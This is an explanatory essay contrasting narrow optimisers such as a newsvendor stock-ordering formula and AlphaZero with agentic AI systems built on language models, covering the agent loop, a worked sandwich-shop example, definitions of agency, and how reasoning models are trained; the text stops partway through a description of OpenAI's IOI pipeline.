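# How agentic AI systems differ from narrow optimisers

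## What is a narrow optimiser, and what is an agentic AI system?

A narrow optimiser is a system built to maximise one stated measure in one domain, using inputs and possible actions that its designers fix in advance. Examples include stock-ordering formulas and programs that play chess or Go. An agentic AI system, or agent, puts a general-purpose model in a loop. The model chooses an action towards a goal, software carries it out, and the model sees the result and chooses again. Many agents write and repair software at a developer's request. Others search the web, answer customers or run small shops. The word "agent" has no agreed definition, and some branches of AI research also use it for game programs. In the sense used here, an agent needs a person to work out much less of a problem in advance than a narrow optimiser does.

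### A stock-ordering formula

One of the smallest useful narrow optimisers fits on a single line. It solves the newsvendor problem, named after a street seller who must decide in the morning how many papers to stock and can do nothing with the leftovers at night. The mathematics dates to 1888, when Francis Edgeworth worked out how much cash a bank should hold to cover random withdrawals.

Suppose a shop buys sandwiches for 1.20 each, sells them for 2.00 and throws away whatever is left at closing time. Daily demand is equally likely to be any number from 50 to 150. How many should the shop order?

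Each extra sandwich costs the shop 1.20 whether or not it sells, and brings in 2.00 only if it does. It is worth ordering as long as the chance of selling it is above 0.6, because 0.6 times 2.00 is 1.20. So the shop should order up to the quantity that demand has a 0.6 chance of exceeding. This is the 0.4 quantile of demand, meaning that demand falls below it with probability 0.4. If demand is uniform between 50 and 150, the quantile is 90, four tenths of the way up the range.

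The general formula, which *Quantum-Enhanced Simulation-Based Optimization for Newsvendor Problems* (2024) sets out with its derivation, is

q* = F⁻¹((s − c) / s)

Here q* is the best order, s the selling price and c the purchase price. F gives the probability that demand is at or below a given number, and its inverse F⁻¹ turns a probability back into a number of items. With the shop's prices, (2.00 − 1.20)/2.00 = 0.4. *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem* (2024) starts from costs instead. A missed sale costs the shop its margin of 0.80 and a leftover costs 1.20, so the right quantile is 0.80/(0.80 + 1.20), which is again 0.4.

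A seller who orders 90 sandwiches sells 82 on an average day and earns 56. Ordering 100, the average demand, earns 55. Ordering 150, to avoid ever running out, earns 20.

No order quantity gives a higher expected profit than 90, but a person had to define the problem before the formula could find that answer. The shop's owner, or a consultant, chose expected daily profit as the objective, the quantity by which a system's results are scored. The same person reduced the shop to one decision, so the action space (the set of actions the system can take) contains only the possible order quantities. Demand was also given in a convenient form, as a known range of equally likely values. The formula can't be used to work out whether customers would pay 2.40 or whether the shop should sell soup.

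Researchers have relaxed the assumption that demand is known. A shop that sells out knows how much it sold but not how much customers wanted, because those who came too late leave no record. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) evaluates ordering rules for this situation by their worst-case regret, which is the most their expected cost can exceed that of the best possible order. These rules learn about demand from data instead of relying on the owner to specify it, but the costs, the score and the single decision remain the same.

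### AlphaZero

Few people would call a one-line formula intelligent, but the case for AlphaZero is much stronger. AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it works. The program is old by the standards of the field, but its parts are unusually easy to tell apart.

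A board game is a clean example of an environment, which is whatever a system observes and acts on. Its states are the positions on the board, and each state has a list of legal moves. A finished game has an outcome z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. This outcome is the only reward. AlphaZero learns by reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial that makes behaviour more likely when it earns reward.

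At its centre is a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, or parameters, written together as θ. The network takes in a position s and puts out two things:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

The first, p, lists a probability for each possible move, as a quick guess at which moves deserve attention. The second, v, is a single number that estimates the outcome of the game from this position.

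AlphaZero uses the network to guide a tree search, which explores the continuations that branch out from the current position, rather than simply playing the move with the highest p. In training, each search consists of 800 simulated lines of play. Each simulation moves down the tree, favouring moves that earlier simulations have seldom tried, that have a high probability in p, and that have led to positions with a high average v. At the end of the line, the network evaluates the position, and the program uses this estimate to update the averages for the moves that led there. After 800 simulations, the program counts how often it tried each move from the current position and converts the counts into proportions, which form a new list of probabilities, π. This list is normally a better guide than p because it is based on looking ahead.

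Training starts from random parameters. The program plays both sides, draws each move at random according to π, and continues until the rules declare a result z. It then adjusts the parameters so as to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs were off:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is the squared gap between the real outcome and the network's estimate. If the network rates a position at 0.3 and the player goes on to win, the gap is 0.7 and the term is 0.49. Reducing this term makes v a better forecast.

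The middle term compares p with π. It multiplies each of the search's proportions by the logarithm of the network's probability for the same move, adds up the products and reverses the sign. The result is smallest when the two lists agree. Suppose a position allows only two moves, and the search spent three quarters of its simulations on a move to which the network had given a probability of 0.2. The term is then about 1.26, and it would fall to 0.56 if the network had given that move 0.75. Reducing the term trains the network to predict the search's results without looking ahead, and the better predictions then improve the next search.

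The last term adds up the squares of all the parameters and multiplies the sum by a constant c. It discourages large parameters, which is a standard way to stop a network from fitting chance features of particular games.

The network and the search together form AlphaZero's policy, the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does next. AlphaZero trained for nine hours on thousands of specialised chips, playing 44 million games of chess against itself. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. It won 28, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined only about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

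AlphaZero uses one architecture for chess, shogi and Go, which *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, finds surprising. The textbook credits AlphaZero with being the first to show that a program can be both general and strong. The generality belongs to the training method, though, because Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance for each game and gave each its own encoding of the board and moves. The chess network takes in 119 eight-by-eight grids of numbers, which record the pieces over the last eight positions, castling rights and similar information. It outputs probabilities over a fixed list of 4,672 moves, from which the program removes the illegal ones. The list has 11,259 entries for shogi and 362 for Go. The chess network has no output that could mean placing a Go stone. AlphaZero also receives the complete rules, which its search uses to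 work out which position follows each move, whether the game is over and who has won.

Before AlphaZero could run the sandwich shop, someone would have to define the shop as a game, with a numerical description of its state, a list of permitted actions, a score, and a simulator that could produce the next day from the current one millions of times. AlphaZero would then have to be retrained from random parameters. This is feasible for ordering sandwiches, though excessive. It is hard to see what the list of actions would contain if the shop had to deal with a supplier whose kitchen had just burned down.

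### The agent loop

The core of an agentic AI system is a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers don't build it for a single task. They train many current models further to work through a problem in intermediate text before answering or acting, and these are called reasoning models. A language model by itself only produces text, and the software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions.

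*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. The harness first assembles a prompt, the text the model will read. The prompt contains standing instructions, a description of each available tool, facts about the local environment (such as the current folder) and the user's request. The model then produces either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a certain program with certain inputs. If it produces a tool call, the harness runs the program, appends the output to the prompt and submits the longer prompt to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final message instead of another tool call. That message may be a report that the work is done or a question for the user.

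A tool is a program that the model can call, such as a search engine, a browser or a code interpreter. Codex has tools for updating its plan and searching the web, and a shell that lets the model run commands on the computer. The shell alone gives the model an enormous action space, because a command can start almost any other program on the machine, within the permissions the user has set.

The growing prompt also serves as the agent's short-term memory. Its length is limited because every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle at one time, including both what it reads and what it writes. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls on a single request and reach that limit. When the text passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version meant to preserve the gist. Other harnesses give the model a tool for keeping notes, which it can consult long after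 the original text is gone.

An early form of this loop dates from October 2022. Until then, researchers had mostly studied reasoning and acting in language models separately. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combined the two with a small formal change. It enlarged an ordinary action space A, such as the commands of a text game, to A ∪ L, where L is the set of everything that one can write in language. An action from L is a "thought". A thought can break a question into parts, or note that a search has failed and that another wording might work. It has no effect on the environment and returns no observation, but it is added to the context, the record of everything the system has seen and done so far, which the model uses to choose its later actions.

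The experiments used the language model PaLM-540B without further training, with one to six worked examples in the prompt. For factual questions, the model could take three actions: open a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on it, and finish with an answer. On Fever, which tests whether a system can judge claims against Wikipedia, combining reasoning with actions scored 60.9 per cent, against 58.9 for actions alone and 56.3 for reasoning alone. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one page, the combination scored 27.4 per cent, slightly below the 29.4 for reasoning alone. In a sample of HotpotQA failures that Yao and colleagues read, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56 per cent when the model could only reason and none when it could search. But the searching version made more reasoning errors and sometimes repeated the same step over and over.

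The larger gains came in a text game of household tasks and a simulated shopping site, where ReAct's success rates were 34 and 10 percentage points above those of systems trained specifically for those tasks by imitation or reinforcement learning. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that the performance came from the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test tasks, not from mixing thoughts with actions. The gains are therefore weaker evidence for mixing the two than they seem. The design is still used despite the dispute, and the loop in Codex has the same structure.

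Published definitions of an agent differ mainly in their lists of parts. *Agentic Software* (Cao, 2026) lists a language model, tools, memory and a planning mechanism. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey, leaves out the separate planner and adds the environment and verifiers, which check a proposed action before it takes effect. Xu describes a loop in which the agent observes the environment, retrieves relevant information from memory, proposes an action, has it checked, carries it out and updates the memory. A model, tools, memory and the loop that connects them are enough for a working definition. It doesn't need a separate planner, because a model can plan by writing its plan down, or verifiers, because simple agents work without them.

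### The same shop, run by an agent

AI agents have run real shops. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs, which evaluates AI systems for safety, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small self-service store in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model could search the web, keep notes, write to a wholesaler, chat with customers and change prices. Its instructions, partly reproduced in Willison's *Project Vend*, were to "generate profits from it by stocking it with popular products" and included a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The model decided what to stock and what to charge, and the store lost money at first. By April 2026 another agent, Luna, was handling hiring, stock, prices and suppliers at a shop in the city's Marina district, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). People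 still do the physical work there (Fortune, 2026).

Now suppose the owner of the sandwich shop gives an agent access to the sales records, the shop's mail, a web browser and a code interpreter, and tells it to "keep this shop profitable". The following run is invented but plausible.

1. The model has no figures yet, so it writes that it should start with sales, and queries the records for the past 60 days. They show a single product, sandwiches at 2.00, with a standing order of 100 a day. On half of the days all 100 were sold.
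2. The model reasons that the sold-out days conceal some demand. It writes a short program that estimates the range of demand and applies the newsvendor formula, and the harness runs it. With a purchase price of 1.20, taken from an old invoice, the output is a range of about 50 to 150 and a best order of 90.
3. An old invoice may be out of date, so the model opens the supplier's recent mail. From Monday a sandwich will cost 1.50. It runs the program again. The best order drops to 75, and expected profit from 56 a day to about 31.
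4. The model changes its plan. Fine-tuning the quantity can recover very little, so it searches for other wholesalers, and finds one that offers similar sandwiches at 1.30 with a minimum order of 80 a day.
5. With 1.30 in the program the best order is 85, which meets the minimum, and expected profit is about 47. The model saves the new terms in its notes and drafts an order.
6. The harness does not allow purchases without approval. The model therefore ends the run with a message that sets out the figures and asks whether the owner agrees to the change of supplier.

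Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a real approval step like this one. In the later phase of the office shop, the agent had no access to a payment interface, so it always had to check with a person before buying anything.

With the old purchase price, the formula alone would have kept the order at 90 sandwiches, earning 29 a day. If the owner had entered the new price, the order would have fallen to 75 and earnings would have been about 31. The other 16 a day come from changing the supplier, a change outside the formula, which only sets the order quantity. The agent still used the formula three times, but it also established that the formula applied, found the right numbers for it, and looked beyond the order quantity once improving it could no longer help much.

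This freedom also allows more mistakes. The model might have mistaken the sales figures for demand, or never opened the mail. The wholesaler's sandwiches might be bad. The owner's instruction doesn't specify the period over which the shop should be profitable or which methods are acceptable, so the model has to interpret it. With the formula, the owner decides these things beforehand, rightly or wrongly.

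### The two designs compared

Cao distinguishes agents from traditional software by when their decision logic is created. Engineers write the logic of traditional software before it receives any input, while an agent's model generates the logic as it runs. This description of traditional software fits the newsvendor formula well but AlphaZero less well, because nobody wrote AlphaZero's knowledge of chess and its search makes a fresh choice in every position. AlphaZero's designers did fix how it chooses and the list of moves it chooses from, so in that looser sense the contrast with agents holds for both.

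| | Narrow optimiser | Agentic AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | One exactly defined measure, such as expected profit or the result of a game | A goal in ordinary language, which the model has to interpret |
| Action space | Fixed in advance: one order quantity, or 4,672 encoded chess moves | Text, plus whatever the tools and permissions allow |
| Source of knowledge | The designer's figures and rules, or training on that one task | Broad training on text, plus what the tools return during the work |
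| How a person specifies the task | With a formula, or with an encoding, rules and a reward, followed by training | With a written instruction and a choice of tools |
| When the steps are decided | The designer fixes the procedure beforehand, and the system computes only a quantity or a move | The model decides them during the work, in the light of earlier results |

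## Is the difference one of kind or of degree?

AI researchers argued over what counts as an agent long before language models could use tools. Their older definitions are broad enough to include a Go program and a thermostat.

The best-known definition comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995. Its chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators, such as motors or a screen. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, objected that this can include every program, if input counts as sensing and output as acting. Russell and Norvig intended the definition to be broad. They offered it as a tool for analysing systems, and remarked that even a pocket calculator could be viewed as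 an agent, though this would hardly help anyone understand the calculator.

Franklin and Graesser's stricter test requires an autonomous agent to be part of an environment, sense it, and act on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and in a way that affects what it senses later. A payroll program fails because its output doesn't normally change its later input, and because it runs once and then stops until someone calls it again. They admit that a thermostat passes, since the heating it switches on changes the temperature it measures next.

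AlphaGo, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, also passes. Each of its moves changes the positions it will face, and it continues until the game is over. Even the newsvendor formula can pass if a program applies it every night to that day's sales and places the next order, because each order limits the sales the program can record and so affects what it senses. If the shop's owner instead works the formula out once on paper, it fails as the payroll program does. The mathematics is the same in both cases, which suggests that agency in this sense has little to do with the gap between a stock formula and an agent that runs the shop.

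### Four scales instead of one line

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, replaced the yes-or-no question with measurement. They compared seven definitions, from Russell and Norvig's to several from the age of language models, and drew out four properties: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control, and its levels follow the scale that car engineers use for self-driving. The levels of three of the properties, slightly shortened, are these:

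| Level | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the person in charge dictates | No goal | No ability in any domain |
| 1 | One automated task, the rest under direct oversight | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | A range of tasks, with a person ready to take over | One goal that needs a complex sequence of actions | A family of related tasks, such as board games |
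| 3 | Most tasks, with human input on critical decisions | A complex goal, split into fairly direct subgoals | Several domains that need different abilities |
| 4 | All tasks, in certain circumstances | Many subgoals to balance and put in order | Most domains of human cognitive work |
| 5 | All tasks, without oversight | Goals of its own making, and underspecified ones | All human cognitive tasks |

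Efficacy, the power to change an environment, depends on how much the system can alter and how much its environment matters to people. A system that can only observe is at E.0, and one with constrained impact in a simulated environment is at E.1. The level rises by one with each step up in impact, from constrained to intermediate to comprehensive. It also rises by one with each step from a simulated environment to one where effects pass through people, and then to the physical world. The top level, E.5, is comprehensive control of a physical environment. One odd result is that a program with complete control of a video game is at E.3, the same level as a robot that can make only small changes to a real room. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the levels as a rough guide that will need adjusting.

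They then scored four systems, including ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot without tools; Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model given tools such as browser control; and Waymo, a driverless car.

| Dimension | AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.3 | A.2 | A.3 | A.4 |
| Efficacy | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Goal complexity | GC.2 | GC.3 | GC.4 | GC.4 |
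| Generality | G.1 | G.3 | G.3 | G.2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same level of autonomy but are two levels apart on every other dimension. AlphaGo was acting by itself years earlier, so the common description of agents as AI that acts by itself doesn't distinguish them from a Go program. Of the four systems, Waymo is the most autonomous, but it can do less varied work than the chatbot, which is the least autonomous.

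AlphaGo and Claude get the same autonomy score for different reasons. AlphaGo gets A.3 because people have to start and end its games, deal with technical faults and enforce tournament rules, while Claude gets it because it can carry out long sequences of actions without direct supervision. AlphaGo arguably deserves A.4, since it chooses its moves without help. Newer agents such as Codex, which make long runs of tool calls, may deserve A.4 too. Neither change would make autonomy the difference between agents and Go programs.

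*Agentic profiles for effective AI governance*, a revised version of the framework, appeared in *Nature* on 12 August 2026. Its abstract, which The Living Library reprints, keeps the four dimensions and the profiles. The profiles are now in the title, and the abstract presents them as guidance for developers, policymakers and the public. The 2025 preprint had offered the same groups an "opportunity to develop governance approaches".

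### What "agentic" means to officials and researchers

The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) reviews existing definitions and separates "AI agents" from "agentic AI". An AI agent perceives its environment and acts on it with some autonomy, using tools as needed to reach specific goals. Agentic AI generally means several co-ordinated agents that divide up tasks and pursue complex objectives over long periods, according to the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*.

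The OECD also distinguishes autonomy from agency, according to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*. Autonomy is acting without direct human involvement. Agency requires the capacity to form goals independently, reason over the long term and adapt strategy, which a thermostat or a basic self-driving car lacks. The OECD paper grades autonomy by whether the system only recommends actions, acts after approval, acts unless someone stops it, or acts entirely alone. A newsvendor formula that sends its orders straight to the supplier would be at the top of this scale, and the sandwich shop agent, which needed the owner's approval to buy anything, near the bottom. Autonomy in this sense depends on permissions, which an owner can quickly change without making the system more or less capable.

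The British government's guidance, *AI Insights* (2025), describes AI agents as "small, specialised pieces of software". This description fits badly with a general-purpose model that can write programs, read mail and look for suppliers. The guidance is more convincing on how AI agents differ from older "legacy agents", which follow fixed steps in response to events. It places the difference in planning, where a language model now helps choose the path the system will follow.

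Some researchers go further than the OECD and define agentic AI by collaboration between agents. Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee (2025), in *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI*, reserve the term for systems of several specialised agents that divide the work. They class Claude's computer use as a single AI agent, although it can look at a screen, control the mouse and keyboard, and build and test software in a loop. Inria (2026), the French computing research institute, also lists collaboration between agents among the main characteristics of agentic AI. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, also distinguish single agents from agentic systems, but inconsistently. They first describe agentic systems as "one or multiple agents" and give the coding assistant Claude Code as an example of the advance they represent, but later define them as multi-agent.

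Counting agents is a poor way to tell an agentic system from a narrow optimiser. In the 1990s, Franklin and Graesser described Sumpy, a program that looked after the files on a computer. Its four subagents wandered through the file system, compressed files, backed them up and put the program to sleep. Sumpy was a multi-agent system by their definition, although it could do little beyond these tasks. A medical review, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, more sensibly holds that neither multiple agents nor external tools are enough to make a system agentic. It requires a system to pursue an explicit goal over repeated interactions, choosing tools or actions, evaluating the results and adapting its next steps.

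### The case for degrees

The best case for a difference of degree comes from *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper by Chai and Railton (2025), a computer scientist and a philosopher. They list seven capacities: representing the environment, having goals, assigning expected values to possible behaviours, deciding between them, planning, learning from mistaken expectations, and doing all this independently. Each capacity can be more or less developed, so agents vary along seven dimensions. A motion-sensitive light switch ranks near the bottom. A sponge larva ranks higher because it can swim towards light, dodge immediate threats and find a place on a reef to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room also ranks higher than the switch. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny the larva or the vacuum cleaner some claim to agency, as long as we are clear about the limits.

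An engineer could also turn the stock formula into the shop agent gradually, by adding a rule for setting prices, then more products, then a list of approved suppliers, then a procedure for reading their price lists. *AI Insights* similarly concedes that engineers could build the flexibility of its simple order-processing example with conventional code, although the code becomes harder to maintain and extend as features multiply. On this view, no single addition makes the program a different kind of thing, but an agent saves a great deal of programming, especially when the work is varied.

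Differences of degree are hard to measure in practice because researchers have not agreed on the scales. Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, use eight, each with "non-agentic" as its lowest level. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) uses preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence. A Go program whose objective never changes would presumably score very high on preference rigidity, perhaps higher than an agent that reconsiders its approach after reading an email.

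Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare four systems on several dimensions, which do not by themselves give a single ranking. Only three of the six possible pairs have a clear order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rates at least as high as AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 on every dimension, and Waymo rates at least as high as AlphaGo on every dimension. In each of the other pairs, both systems are ahead on at least one dimension. Calling one system "more agentic" than another therefore often has no definite meaning until someone decides how much each dimension should count.

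### The case for a difference in kind

*Mind the Gap* (2026), a survey of eleven regulatory and industry frameworks, criticises them for treating autonomy as a scale. It argues that the change is structural, because a model that used to produce one answer now runs in a repeating loop with tools. This distinguishes agents from chatbots more clearly than from narrow optimisers, since thermostats and AlphaGo also run in loops.

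A better argument starts from the combination of three features: generality, an open-ended set of actions, and goals given in language. Each exists without the others. A chatbot can discuss almost any subject but cannot act on it. An ordinary script can have access to every command on a computer, but it runs only those its author wrote down. A voice-controlled thermostat takes its goal in words but can only switch the heating on or off.

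The change of supplier in the sandwich shop depended on all three features. Without a general model, the system could not have used a message about prices that nobody had planned for. Without a browser, it could only have advised the owner to look for other suppliers. And if the instruction had been to choose tomorrow's order quantity, finding a new wholesaler would have been outside the task. Removing any one feature would have prevented the change entirely, whereas if the features merely added up, it would only have reduced the gain. The shop is an invented case, so it shows how such a combination could work but not how often it does.

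Chai and Railton describe their seven capacities as a "functional kind" because the capacities work together to let a system pursue a goal over time in changing circumstances. They expect types of agent to form clusters, and clusters can differ in kind even if some systems fall between them. Similarly, Franklin and Graesser expected their own definition of an agent to fail around the edges, as they thought any real-world category would.

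*From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* makes the stronger claim that modern systems can adjust their own criteria of success as well as their actions. Chai and Railton are more cautious. They write that, for now, people mostly supply the goals, and the systems' freedom lies in forming subgoals and carrying out plans. The three-feature argument doesn't depend on which view is right.

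### A driverless car and a chatbot

Waymo is highly autonomous and fairly narrow, which is easy to describe as a difference of degree but harder to fit into a division by kind. Russell and Norvig chose an automated taxi as an example because driving presents no limit to new combinations of circumstances. But the taxi has only a few controls: steering, accelerator, brake, signals, horn and display. If the road to the airport is closed, the car can take another road, but it can't book the passenger a train. By the three-feature test, Waymo is on the narrow side.

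Waymo's taxi is not a clear case of a narrow optimiser either. Russell and Norvig want their taxi to be safe, fast, legal, comfortable and profitable, and point out that some of these goals conflict. An engineer could weight the goals and combine them into a single measure, but choosing the weights would be a large part of the problem. Anyone who thinks there are two kinds of system has to add a third for Waymo or accept that it falls somewhere between them.

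Chatbots are also hard to classify. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place ChatGPT-3.5 above AlphaGo in efficacy, because its answers can influence what people think and do. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) excludes basic chatbots. It sets three minimum requirements for an agent: a measurable effect on the environment, goal-directed behaviour that goes beyond optimisation, and an awareness of state that lasts between interactions. Only systems that meet all three are placed on a spectrum. This is a reasonable compromise between a difference of kind and one of degree, but whether a system meets the threshold depends on what one counts as part of it. If the shop's owner pastes the supplier's mail into a chatbot, follows its advice and reports the result, the two together form an agent loop in which the owner does what tools would otherwise do.

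Software could replace the owner a little at a time. The chatbot's model could get a search tool, then a code interpreter, then access to the mail, then permission to spend. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the same underlying model can have a very different profile depending on its tools and surroundings, and each of these additions is a small step on their scales. The behaviour need not change in equally small steps. The model can't discover the supplier's new price until it has access to the mail, however good its other tools are. So the ingredients vary by degree, but some results appear only when enough of them are present. Profiles alone can't show how often this happens in real systems, because their levels are judgements. Finding out requires keeping the task fixed, changing the model, the tools or the instruction one at a time, and measuring what the system can still do.

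## What does a general reasoning model contribute?

The sandwich shop agent could tell that sales on sold-out days understate demand and that an old invoice may be out of date, although nobody had trained its model to run a shop. It could also work out in writing what to do next. Developers give a reasoning model this knowledge and ability in two main stages of training.

### Predicting text, then solving problems

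In the first stage, the model learns to predict text. Software cuts a huge collection of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network receives the beginning of a passage and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts its parameters to reduce the loss

−log p(actual next token)

Suppose a passage begins "The supplier raised its prices, so the shop's profit" and continues with "fell". The loss is 1.39 if the network gave "fell" a probability of 0.25, and 0.69 if it gave "fell" a probability of 0.5. Grammar allows "rose" as readily as "fell", so a good prediction here requires some grasp of how costs affect profit. Similarly, predicting the next line of a program requires some grasp of what the program does. The text supplies the right answers, so people don't have to label anything, and the training can cover almost any subject people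 write about.

Developers usually follow this with examples of good responses, so that the model answers a request instead of merely continuing it. The second main stage is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems with a known result or programming tasks with a set of tests. A simple version works like this:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, each with intermediate reasoning and a final answer. The attempts differ because the software draws each token at random, according to the model's probabilities.
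2. A program checks the final answers and gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The program subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so the right attempts score 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.
4. Training adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the attempts with positive scores more likely, and those in the others less likely.

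The reward depends only on the final answer, but the adjustment covers the whole attempt, including the reasoning. Developers therefore don't have to specify what good reasoning looks like. If attempts that double-check a calculation reach the right answer more often, double-checking becomes more common. According to OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), this kind of training helped o1, the company's first large reasoning model, correct errors, break up complex tasks and try another approach when one failed.

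The same paper indicates how much the second stage can add. Codeforces is a website that holds programming contests and rates the contestants. In simulated Codeforces contests, GPT-4o, a language model without reasoning training, reached a rating of 808, in the 11th percentile. An early version of o1 reached 1258, and o1 itself reached 1673, in the 89th percentile.

### Why AlphaZero could start from nothing

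AlphaZero could start from random parameters because every game of chess ends with a result, even if both players move at random. Two equally bad players still win and lose games against each other, so the system has results to learn from almost immediately. Self-play also gives it an opponent that improves at the same rate as it does.

Random text almost never solves a problem, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^1000 texts of 200 tokens and only a vanishingly small share of them answer any given question. If every attempt is wrong, every reward equals the average, so all the scores in step 3 are zero and the model learns nothing. The first stage of training raises the chance of a correct attempt. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of 20 has a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^64) of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If it solves the problem once in a million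 attempts, the chance is less than 0.01 per cent.

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, recommends imitating people's solutions to get a model's success rate above zero. After that, the model usually does better by learning from its own attempts, because its strengths differ from those of people.

Programs that learn from scratch tend to acquire narrow skills. Quanta Magazine's *Machines Learn Better if We Teach Them the Basics* uses the video game Snake as an example. A program can learn by trial and error to steer a growing snake towards apples on a flat grid. If the grid becomes larger and three-dimensional, the snake comes across apples by chance much less often, which slows learning exponentially, and the program's experience on the flat grid helps little. A person who knew the old game would adapt quickly.

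Starting from language may limit a model to what it absorbed from text. In tests on openly available models, reinforcement learning raised the share of problems that a model solved at the first attempt, but not the share that it solved at least once in 256 attempts. This suggests that the training mostly made existing abilities more reliable. AlphaGo, by contrast, found moves that surprised professional players. The limit probably does not apply to the models that solved research problems in 2026, but nobody outside the companies that developed them can run the same test.

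### Yao's argument about prior knowledge

Shunyu Yao, ReAct's first author, turned these observations into a general explanation of why agents began to work. Yao's essay *The Second Half* (2025) divides reinforcement learning into three components: the algorithm, the environment and the priors, meaning what a system knows before training. For a long time researchers concentrated on the algorithm. OpenAI then focused on environments, building Gym, a standard collection of games, and later projects that tried to turn the internet and the computer into a game. This approach produced a strong player of the video game Dota and a skilful robotic hand, but it never came close to producing a system that could use a computer or browse the web, and a system trained in one domain was no use in another. Yao concludes that the missing component was the priors.

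Knowledge from language wasn't enough by itself, though. In 2019 Yao began training GPT-2, an early language model, to play text adventure games. The resulting agent, CALM, needed millions of training steps to improve at a single game, and the skill didn't carry over to new games. People do much better on their first try. Yao's explanation is that people can think as well as choose commands such as opening a chest. They can reason that the dungeon is dangerous, that they need a weapon, that none is in sight and that a locked chest might contain one. ReAct gave language models the same option by adding thoughts to the list of possible actions.

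In classical reinforcement learning, letting an agent think before it acts looks like a terrible idea. Yao gives the example of two boxes, one of which contains a million dollars. A random choice is worth $500,000 on average, but adding 98 empty boxes reduces this to $10,000, and adding infinitely many reduces it to zero. Thoughts are like empty boxes because they earn no reward and their number is unlimited. But a model trained on a great deal of text doesn't choose thoughts at random. It is more likely to produce the kind that people write down before making a good decision, and these improve the choice that follows. AlphaZero's network guides its search in a similar way, but only in the one game it was trained on.

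Yao admits that this explanation is incomplete. The essay concludes that with the right priors, and with reasoning among the available actions, the algorithm may be the most trivial part of reinforcement learning. This claim is only about the choice of algorithm. The 865-point gap between GPT-4o and o1 on Codeforces suggests that training still matters a great deal.

The idea that language helps systems to generalise is older than the essay. Eric Jang's *To Understand Language is to Understand Generalization* (2021) suggested using language models to "bolt generalization" onto areas such as robotics. Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues at Apple later tested a version of this idea. They kept a language model's parameters fixed and used reinforcement learning to adapt it to tasks in which it received written instructions and images and produced actions. The system succeeded on 42 per cent of 1,000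 tasks that it had not met in training, 1.7 times the rate of other common learned systems. This result supports the part of Yao's argument about prior knowledge, but it doesn't show whether written reasoning helps, because the system went straight from instructions and images to actions.

### A hand-built pipeline against a more general model

The clearest experiment on general and specialised reasoning comes from OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, which compared o1-ioi, a version of o1 specialised for programming contests, with o3, its more general successor. Newer models have long since overtaken both, but the comparison is still valuable because it used the same problems and the same limit on submissions.

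The contest was the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming competition for secondary-school students. Contestants have ten hours to solve six problems, worth 600 points in total, and may submit up to 50 programs for each problem. Each problem is divided into subtasks with their own points.

OpenAI made o1-ioi by continuing o1's reinforcement learning with an emphasis on hard programming problems. Engineers then built a procedure around it:

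1. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask, using a version of the problem statement without the other subtasks.
2. It also wrote programs that generated random test inputs, and others that checked whether the inputs obeyed the rules of the subtask. The pipeline kept an input if at least 75 per cent of the checkers accepted it, and used 256 inputs per subtask.
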